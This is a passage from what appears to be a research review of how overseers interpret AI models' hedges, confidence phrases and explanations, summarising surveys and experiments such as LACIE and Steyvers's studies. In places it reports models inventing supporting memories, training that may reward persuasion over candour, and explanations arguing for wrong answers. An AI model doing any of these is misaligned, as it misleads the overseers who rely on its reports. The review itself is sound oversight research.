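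The panel could also have changed its definitions to suit its readers. Ho, Budescu and others asked the American respondents in the multinational survey what the four phrases meant in daily use, and chose new boundaries to fit their answers. Budescu reports that about 40% of British and Australian readings then matched the meaning of the word, compared with 26% under the official definitions. This gain is about as large as the one from printing the ranges, and it doesn't require readers to learn anything. But part of it is automatic, because the everyday ranges for the extreme phrases are much wider than the panel's, so more readings fall inside them. The wider range would also make "very likely" less informative.

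Budescu and colleagues found that each person's figures for a phrase were fairly stable from sentence to sentence, but that figures differed widely between people. These differences had no systematic link to age, sex or attitudes to climate change. A correction fitted to each reader might therefore work better than one conversion table for everybody, although an organisation would have to test its overseers to build it.

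Numerical probabilities can also be ambiguous, because people may disagree about what the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three in ten of the days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose that reading. In the European cities, people preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area".

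The same could happen when an AI model reports 90% confidence in a 200-line patch. The figure may mean that nine in ten such patches work, but an overseer could take it to mean that 90% of this patch works, and search for 20 faulty lines.

### Language models as readers of the same words

Most studies that extend these surveys to AI ask the model to interpret the probability words. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) took 17 phrases to which 123 people had assigned numbers in an existing survey. They placed each phrase in short sentences and asked the models for a number. One prompt gave the statement "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model how probable it thought this was.

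In the preprint, GPT-3.5 differed from people by a statistically significant amount on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4 on 12. The team later published the study in the journal *npj Complexity*, and Ballon's article *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, from the team's institute, gives the count as 13 of 17. One of the larger gaps was for "likely", which people put at about two-thirds and GPT-4 at nearly four-fifths. GPT-4's median was the same as people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

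Even a small difference could be statistically significant, as with "probable", where GPT-3.5's median was only 5 points from people's. The wording of the prompt may also have affected the figures, because it asked what the model itself thought would happen. Some of the test sentences were about everyday matters, such as museums getting crowded at weekends, where a model's general knowledge could affect its answer as much as the probability word does. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that it isn't clear how well the 123 survey volunteers represent readers in general.

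Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, warns that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance while the reader takes it to mean about 65%. If so, the overseer in the running example would check an answer that was worth accepting, and lose 1 instead of 0.8. But the survey asked the models what "likely" means when someone else writes it, and didn't record when they choose the word themselves.

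A second experiment came closer to that. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked it to choose the phrase that best described the chance of the next one falling within a given interval. It did better than random guessing on all four measures of consistency. But it often chose the same phrase for several intervals even as the chance rose, so a reader could not have told which of them were more likely.

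*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) covers 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most are much newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers replaced long ago. The researchers gave each model 11 expressions with no surrounding sentence and asked for a number ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

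On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. Their figures matched people's almost exactly for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but were somewhat higher for most of the other words. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85% instead of 100%, while the models' sum to about 96%, so the models average about 5 points higher per word for this pair. They are 1 to 4 points higher per word for the other two pairs in which they differ from people. These differences are far smaller than GPT-4's 15 points on "likely", but the two studies used different human figures and prompts, so this doesn't prove that newer models have improved.

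If models mean the same thing by these words when writing as when reading, this kind of shift affects oversight in opposite ways depending on the phrasing. An overseer who reads "This fix is likely to work" will have too little confidence in the fix and will probably check it too much. An overseer who reads "This fix is unlikely to fail" will underestimate the risk and so probably check too little.

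"Possible" shows the widest gap, 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average combines two readings, since some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near a half. Kent had noticed the same two uses, one for anything that isn't ruled out and one for low odds, and wanted to reserve the word for cases where nobody could give odds. So a warning that a script has "possibly" deleted customer records would alarm one overseer far more than another, and no single correction would work for both.

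Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the models use probability words consistently. They gave a model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. A model that answered "50" every time would have been 25 points off, and four smaller models did worse than that. The leading models therefore translate consistently between numbers and words, but the test doesn't show whether they can report their own confidence, because the experimenters supplied the numbers.

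### Whether a model's hedge has a stable meaning

If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, overseers would misread it at first but could later learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

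The result matches each hedge to a level of the model's own confidence. For GPT-5, that level missed the model's actual confidence by 11 points on average on new questions from the same set, and by 26 points on questions from another set. Across all 13 models, the average error was 8 to 16 points within a set and 12 to 29 points between sets. An overseer who had learned exactly how much confidence "I think" signals in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions would be far off on its answers to medical questions. This error comes from the model's wording, so even a skilled reader could not avoid it.

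The hedges also differed little from one another. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of their average confidence levels was 16% of the mean. If that mean were 80%, a hedge's average confidence would typically be within about 13 points of it, which is hardly more than the error on a single hedge within one set. Much of the apparent consistency in how some models ranked their hedges from one set to the next came from counting plain sentences as hedges. Without them, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, a reader loses little information by treating every hedge as "not sure".

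Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the smallest errors between sets, at only 12 points, but the meanings of its hedges were also among the least varied, which makes them easier to predict. The measure also counts a model as confident if it repeats the same answer every time, even if its training gave it no good reason to be confident.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers people assign to 115 probability expressions, each from an average of 336 ratings. They used these numbers to translate the hedges that models attached to their own answers, in effect testing how well an average reader could tell right answers from wrong ones. The translated hedges did better than chance (an AUC above 0.5) in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance, so an average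 reader would have been more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

They then replaced the human figures with values fitted to each model's record of right and wrong answers, and the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better. These values form the conversion table from the earlier example, built from data. The table recovers information in the model's words that ordinary readers would miss. Given Liu and Cohan's results, it would probably need refitting for each kind of task. The models in this experiment also had a list of expressions in their instructions and worked examples to copy, so they may hedge less informatively without them.

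Surveys of people measure how they read probability words from other people or from an unspecified source, and tests of models measure what the models understand by the words or how they hedge. Neither is enough to calculate h − v for a single message, which requires knowing both how a model used the word and how a person read it in that message. Overseers also see "likely" beside a code change or a scan, and they know that a machine wrote it. Mayn and colleagues' shape game suggests that this knowledge alone can change how people read the word. Wark's results are somewhat reassuring about context, since the figures intelligence officers most often gave for a word in a sentence were within 10 points of those for the word alone. However, Wark tested only one sentence per expression, and all the writers were human.

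## Experiments on statements of confidence

Unlike surveys of word meanings, an experiment can record how confident the model was in a particular answer and how confident a reader became after reading it. Steyvers and colleagues collected both figures, using 301 participants in the United States and three models that are now outdated: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers took the probability each model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence. GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each answer again, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these probabilities. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

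In the first experiment, 122 people read default explanations, which the models wrote when simply asked to explain their answers. In the second, 179 people read explanations in which the models had been told to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers used the ratings from the second experiment to estimate how well readers would do if the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model and questions | AUC: model | AUC: readers, default | AUC: readers, matched | ECE: model | ECE: readers, default | ECE: readers, matched |
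|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

With default explanations, readers did little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the discrimination gap was 0.14 to 0.19. The calibration gap was about as large for the two models tested on multiple-choice questions, but only 0.02 for GPT-4o.

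### How much of the gap is misreading

One exam question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's default explanation stated that the answer was velocity, gave the physics, and then restated the answer. It did not indicate how confident the model was. If a model explains all its answers in this flat tone, even a perfect reader cannot tell the strong answers from the weak ones by their wording. Most of the discrimination gap is therefore due to the wording, and readers probably reached 0.59 by noticing that some explanations made little sense.

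Readers have to decide how much confidence a plain statement deserves. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of answers from an imaginary AI agent to very hard questions about capital cities. The participants could rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and just as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

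The same researchers found that models from 2023 included a phrase expressing confidence or doubt in only 5% of their answers unless the prompt encouraged it. A plain statement from such a model therefore conveys no more than the model's average confidence. Readers who take it as a sign of certainty misread it, and their mistake probably explains part of the calibration gap.

The choice of questions may account for another part of the gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to spread the models' confidence evenly across the scale, which overrepresented hard questions. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected the usual 85% would look overconfident by 22 points without having misread anything. For GPT-3.5, the selection lowered accuracy from 63% to 55%. But the selection can't explain the whole gap,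 because PaLM 2's readers had the largest calibration error even though its accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

The effect of length is a clearer case of misreading. In the second experiment, the phrase of confidence came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The prompt determined the length, so length was not evidence of the model's confidence. Readers still trusted answers with short explanations more than those with none, and answers with long explanations most.

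In the readers' defence, a longer explanation gives more reasons, and good reasons are evidence. But if people had been weighing the reasons, right answers should have stood out more clearly from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between them. (Both figures are low because the models claimed to be sure or unsure on instruction, whatever their actual confidence.)

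### Matching the words to the model's confidence

To study matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues reused ratings from the second experiment instead of running a new one. They kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings for "not sure" when the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "somewhat sure" when it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" when it was above 0.75.

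They chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same ratings, which inflates the results. But the improvement doesn't depend on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

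Matched wording closed between 35% and 65% of the discrimination gap. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable because three phrases can't convey every level of a model's confidence. With GPT-4o, readers ended up better calibrated than the model (an error of 0.11 versus 0.14), because the model was somewhat underconfident and readers trusted its answers slightly more than its confidence implied.

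Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve when the model's wording matched its confidence. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but they knew too little to correct them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. An overseer who can run a test or consult a specialist would benefit more from the same warning.

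### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

Some of the earliest evidence on hedges comes from 2023, when search engines had just begun to answer questions with language models. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. Three other groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

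When the system never hedged, people agreed with it 81% of the time and answered 64% of questions correctly. With general hedges such as "It's not clear", they agreed 78% of the time and got 68% right. With first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure", they agreed 75% of the time and got 73% right. The group without AI got 74% right. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. It did not differ significantly from the group with general hedges, so the experiment does not establish that first-person hedges work better than general ones.

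Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group suggests the opposite. With general hedges, agreement fell from 85% for unhedged answers to 71% for hedged ones. With first-person hedges, it fell only from 80% to 73%, which was not statistically significant. This may be because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, including the answers it didn't hedge. That group also rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 in the group without hedges and 3.4 in the group with general ones.

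Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that people interpreted the hedges correctly. Half of the system's answers were wrong and people did better without it, so anything that made them more suspicious of it was likely to help.

Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 attributed the hedge to the system being unable to answer that particular question. Those who read "It's not clear" more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources (52% against 41%), while those who read "I'm not sure" more often blamed the system's own limitations (21% against 7%). A few thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to appear thoughtful. These beliefs would lead to different decisions. An overseer who thinks the question is hard for anyone would send it to a specialist, one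 who thinks only the system is weak would turn to any competent source, and one who takes the hedge for legal caution may ignore it.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) compared uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data with uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In the experiment, 240 people worked with AI predictions of health insurance costs. They relied on the predictions less when they saw either kind of uncertainty than when they saw none, and randomness reduced their reliance more.

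This seems backwards. Chance variation in costs limits every forecaster, so the model's estimate may still be the best available, whereas someone better informed could improve on the estimate of a model that lacks knowledge. People who abandon the model more readily when costs vary by chance may be mistaking a statement about the world for a sign that the model is weak. But the finding concerns what people did with the predictions, and they may have had other reasons for setting them aside.

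### Confidence in an answer and in its parts

A single hedge or percentage covers a whole answer, although a model may be sure of one step and doubtful of the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions and answers from GPT-4o-mini, of which half were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, with one of four displays:

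- no indication of uncertainty
- a bar with one score for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing points, each with its own score
- the text itself, with a darker red background behind words the model was less certain to choose

Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram did not change agreement but made people check less. They clicked on the sources for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also became less confident in their own answers, as did people who saw the single bar. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

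The word scores are especially easy to misread. They show how likely the model was to write a given word next, not how likely the statement is to be true. A model may split its probability between two synonyms in a true sentence, which lowers the score of each, and then give a false drug name a high score. Someone who takes unshaded text to be reliable would trust the drug name. This mistake could explain the rise in agreement, but the researchers did not ask participants what they thought the shading meant. One participant complained of not understanding how the system determined its certainty.

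People may have relied on the diagram instead of checking answers. Twelve of those who saw it gave reasons for not verifying answers, such as trusting the AI or finding its summary complete, compared with five who saw the bar and four who saw the shading. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the display style, because each level had its own style. The researchers also didn't correct the model's scores for overconfidence, and doing so might have changed people's behaviour and perhaps their accuracy.

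Good calibration might not remove the problem, because it is measured across many answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may put too much trust in a precise number even when the model is well calibrated overall. This warning is one of the paper's stated limitations, not a finding from an experiment on readers.

### Hedges in a second language

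Bilingual people may read the same hedge differently in each of their languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the experiment with capital cities, they saw only the opening of the model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer.

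Readers relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Readers of Japanese also gave less weight to hedges, relying on hedged openings more often than they did in English.

Readers who discount GPT-4o's hedges in Japanese may not be misreading them. Japanese speakers hedge more by convention, and so does GPT-4o in Japanese, where 59% of the confidence phrases it produced were hedges. A hedge added out of habit conveys less doubt, so a reader who discounts it has understood it correctly. Showing that readers misread the hedges would require evidence that they discount them more than the model's accuracy justifies. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it used weaker wording, so its hedges were a poor guide to its accuracy anyway.

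Rathi and colleagues combine the behaviour of readers and models in one measure:

overreliance risk = P(reader relies | strong wording) × P(answer is wrong | strong wording)

Multiplying the readers' reliance by the model's error rate gives 7.5% for GPT-4o in English (0.663 × 0.113) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149). More of the difference comes from the error rate, which is 32% higher in Japanese, than from reliance, which is 19% higher.

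Multiplying the two figures assumes they are independent, meaning that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The participants had little way to tell right answers from wrong ones because they never saw the answers. The error rates also came from different questions, translated from a multiple-choice exam. In practice, readers see the whole answer and may notice that something is wrong with it. If English readers relied on only 40% of the wrong answers with strong wording, the risk would be 4.5% instead of 7.5%. If the errors were on subjects readers knew nothing about, the risk could rise as high as 11.3%, the full error rate.

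The measure also leaves out how often strong wording occurs. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and, given the number of hedges, in at most 41% of its Japanese answers. If the Japanese share was below about 27%, readers of Japanese would rely on fewer strongly worded errors per hundred answers than readers of English. They might still rely on as many errors overall if they trusted more hedged answers that were wrong.

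### Raters who mark down hedges

Zhou and colleagues also looked for a dislike of hedges in the data used to train models. In the comparisons behind one public reward model, where people or other sources had marked one of two texts as better, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Strong wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without particularly liking certainty.

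The reward model trained on these comparisons had a much more visible bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, strongly worded ones 0.8 and hedged ones −1.9. In the GPT and LLaMA-2 families, models trained with RLHF used strong wording more often than hedges, while the base models did the opposite.

The comparisons alone can't prove that raters object to hedges. The hedged texts may have been worse, perhaps because models hedge more when they know less. Fein and colleagues later avoided this problem for reward models by changing only the opening words of an answer, and they still found a penalty for hedging. Their tests don't show whether human raters would also penalize hedges.

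Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, tried to counter overconfidence by building a listener into the training. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model to be trained, called the speaker, writes ten answers to a trivia question.
2. A program removes the answer itself from each text, leaving the wording and the supporting details.
3. A second model, the listener, reads what is left and gives the probability that it would accept the answer.
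4. The training favours texts that make the listener accept right answers and reject wrong ones. It treats the acceptance of a wrong answer as the worst outcome, worse than the rejection of a right one.

Training with this simulated listener raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. Rewarding correct answers without regard to the listener raised it only to 0.58 and 0.65, respectively.

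A model is an imperfect stand-in for a human listener. Models tend to read hedges as more confident than people do, and Petridis and colleagues found that larger models don't reliably avoid this bias. In LACIE, the cut-off for accepting an answer was the median of the listener's own probabilities, so a bias that raised all of them equally wouldn't change which answers it accepted. But if the bias affected some phrases more than others, the speaker could still learn wording that people would misread.

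The method was also tested on people. Five annotators judged answers that Mistral-7B gave before and after training, skipping questions they already knew the answer to. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from before training and 17 of 41 from after. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from before training and 30 of 37 from after. The result is encouraging, but five people is a very small sample.

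Better reading of hedges may not explain all of the improvement. In the automatic tests, the trained model gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, compared with under 1% before training. If it did the same in the human test, some of the responses people rejected contained no usable answer. The researchers also presented the answers as coming from a teammate, and people may read an AI's words differently.

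Training a model on a listener's reactions can reward persuasion as well as candour. The training depends on whether the answer is right and whether the listener accepts it, but not on whether the supporting details are true. The untrained models often supported their answers with invented memories, such as having read about an event at school. After training, the model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. It also became rather rude, answering a question about the date of Pearl Harbor with "Duh". That tone might help an overseer spot confident answers, but an invented detail in a correct answer could mislead them about something else.

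### From quiz players to trained overseers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public answering questions they knew little about. The researchers intended this, because someone who already knows the answer doesn't need the model's confidence. Trained overseers can often judge the content directly, so they may be less impressed by a long explanation. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people who thought they knew a subject were no better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors in it, but they rated their own knowledge and were not experts.

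Overseers also work with the same model for months, so they can learn its habits. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) studied this kind of learning with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a cloud of moving coloured dots, the AI's claim about which colour was the most common, and its confidence as a percentage. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the percentage was the only useful clue.

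Participants trusted the AI too much at first. According to the researchers' model of their learning, they expected it to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. They soon learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence. Their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. Learning was much harder when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy then rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

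The AI in this experiment was unusually easy to learn. Its bias never changed, and an ideal observer could have used its percentages to judge 97% of answers correctly. Real models are less consistent. Liu and Cohan found that the same hedge can mean different things on different kinds of question, and a new version of a model may use hedges differently again.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people still misread an AI agent after its statements of confidence become reliable. In a game of 50 rounds, their imaginary agent used strong wording for five wrong answers among the first 20, then used its phrases correctly for the rest. Players scored 86% on the rounds in which the phrases were reliable, compared with 97% for players whose agent had been reliable throughout. Players whose agent had been too modest at first scored 98% once it became reliable. Each group had only 25 people, and the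 researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players. Still, an overseer who has caught a model being confidently wrong may go on misreading it after the developer has fixed the fault.

Experience is also of limited use without feedback. The policy officers in Wark's survey read intelligence estimates as part of their work and still disagreed about what some phrases meant. Li and Steyvers gave their participants feedback within seconds, and half of the AI's answers were wrong, so each person saw about 25 errors in a nine-minute session. An overseer whose model is right 95% of the time would need about 500 decisions to encounter 25 errors, and would learn from them only if somebody later found out which answers were wrong.

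## Experiments on explanations

A statement of confidence gives an overseer grounds to trust or doubt an answer as a whole, while an explanation should let them judge the answer for themselves. Some explanations describe the model, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it most or showing its formula. Others give reasons to believe the answer, such as a paragraph of supporting facts from a chatbot.

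Misreading is easiest to isolate when an explanation is guaranteed to be accurate, because any error about what it conveys must then be the reader's. The main experiments of this kind predate ChatGPT and used models that estimated apartment prices or sorted reviews, so they are better evidence about how people read explanations than about today's AI.

### Highlighted words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background. The researchers chose the shades at random, without using a model, but presented a deeper red as a sign that the word had counted for more when a model judged the review. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to this fictional model.

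There is no correct shade of red for a rating of 5, so the researchers couldn't mark any rating as wrong. Instead they tested whether anything besides colour affected the ratings. Colour had by far the largest effect, but people also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell. Ratings also rose gradually over the course of the experiment, and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than other words of the same colour.

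The effect of meaning may come from participants overruling the colours rather than misreading them. One participant noted that the AI had coloured a full stop red but gave it only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Some readers of the climate panel's printed ranges may also have understood the ranges and overruled them.

In a later study in the same paper, sixty people saw scores from a real model, sometimes as shading and sometimes as bar charts in which every word had a bar of the same width. The effect of word length disappeared with the bar charts, which suggests that it came from the larger patch of red behind a long word rather than from a belief that long words matter more.

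A third group, of 25 German speakers, rated sentences from a supposed fact-checking model. Word length affected their ratings too, and so did a word's position in the sentence, which had made no difference in English. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of length with texts from Wikipedia.

Schuff and colleagues also tried correcting the values by lightening the words that people were likely to overrate and darkening the others. This removed the upward drift, but word length still distorted people's ratings, in a different way. Changing the display reduced the word-length distortion more than correcting the values did.

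### Charts and visible formulas

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each participant had charts from one of two tools. One tool builds a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact about a person, so its charts show exactly what the model computes. The other, SHAP, assigns each fact a share of a more complicated model's prediction.

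The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. One participant who missed it said that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

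Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. When asked what the score on a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6% described it accurately and 16.4% described it partly accurately. More than half showed no understanding of the score and often mistook it for the prediction itself.

About half of those surveyed saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for use as everyone else did. Believing false labels is not misreading, but the similar ratings show how little the decision depended on what the charts contained. People who read the charts more accurately, or had worked with machine learning for longer, were less willing to use the model.

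A reader can also understand an explanation correctly and still miss an error. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The simpler version of the formula used only the number of bathrooms, at $350,000 each, and the floor area, at $1,000 per square foot.

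People who saw the simpler formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had evidently read it correctly. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

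Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing it out. Participants who saw the formula but not the message corrected the price less, as before, but seeing the formula made no significant difference among those who saw the message.

A mistaken belief about the model may also have helped the people without a formula. In the first two experiments, everyone had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. People without a formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed low. Their guesses were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates, and probably pulled those estimates down towards a more sensible price.

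### Written reasons

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, 84% for reviews and 65% for the law questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for reviews, and an argument of one or two sentences for the law questions. People wrote these arguments because no program of the time could do it well, and they wrote one for each answer the AI might recommend, including the wrong ones.

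Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when shown the AI's confidence alone and 88% when also shown highlighted words. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help. They also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may soon have stopped trusting the AI. The harm from an explanation therefore seems to depend on how well people can judge the answer on their own.

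Bansal and colleagues also tested a system that explained the two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Steyvers and colleagues also found, using matched wording, that doubting an answer did not help people find a better one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test for language models. It gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. The questions were chosen because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got them right. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the summer of 2024.

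The last two columns below apply the earlier formulas for sensitivity (telling right from wrong) and criterion (reluctance to reject) to the group averages.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
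| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A sensitivity below zero means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising when the questions were chosen to be hard. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones but hardly changed how readily they rejected answers overall. Explanations mostly made people more reluctant to reject any answer, right or wrong.

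Whether that reluctance does harm depends on the stakes. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. If half the answers are right, explanations do more harm than good when accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In the running example it is three times as bad, because accepting an error instead of checking it adds 3 to the loss, and a needless check adds 1.

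Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers. Explanations without sources scored almost the same for right answers (5.52 out of 7) as for wrong ones (5.51).

Readers' mistakes may be partly due to how the explanations were produced. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct, so the text did not report what the model would have concluded. The researchers say these explanations resembled what GPT-4o wrote when they simply asked it the question. Nobody designed these explanations to mislead, whereas in experiments with deliberately deceptive explanations, the deception causes the false belief.

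Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other nine. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer of these clues that an answer is wrong.

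### How a reason becomes evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants commented that they had rejected Theta's answer when it gave no explanation. Treating a missing explanation as a sign of error makes sense with people, who usually find it harder to argue for a wrong answer than for a right one, but it fails with a model that argues equally well for both.

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that the overseer thinks a good argument is twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. The reasoning then runs as follows:

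1. Before reading the argument, the overseer puts the odds that the answer is right at 7 to 3.
2. The argument looks good, so they double the odds to 14 to 3, which is a probability of 82%.
3. This is above the threshold of 75% from the running example, so they accept the answer without checking it.

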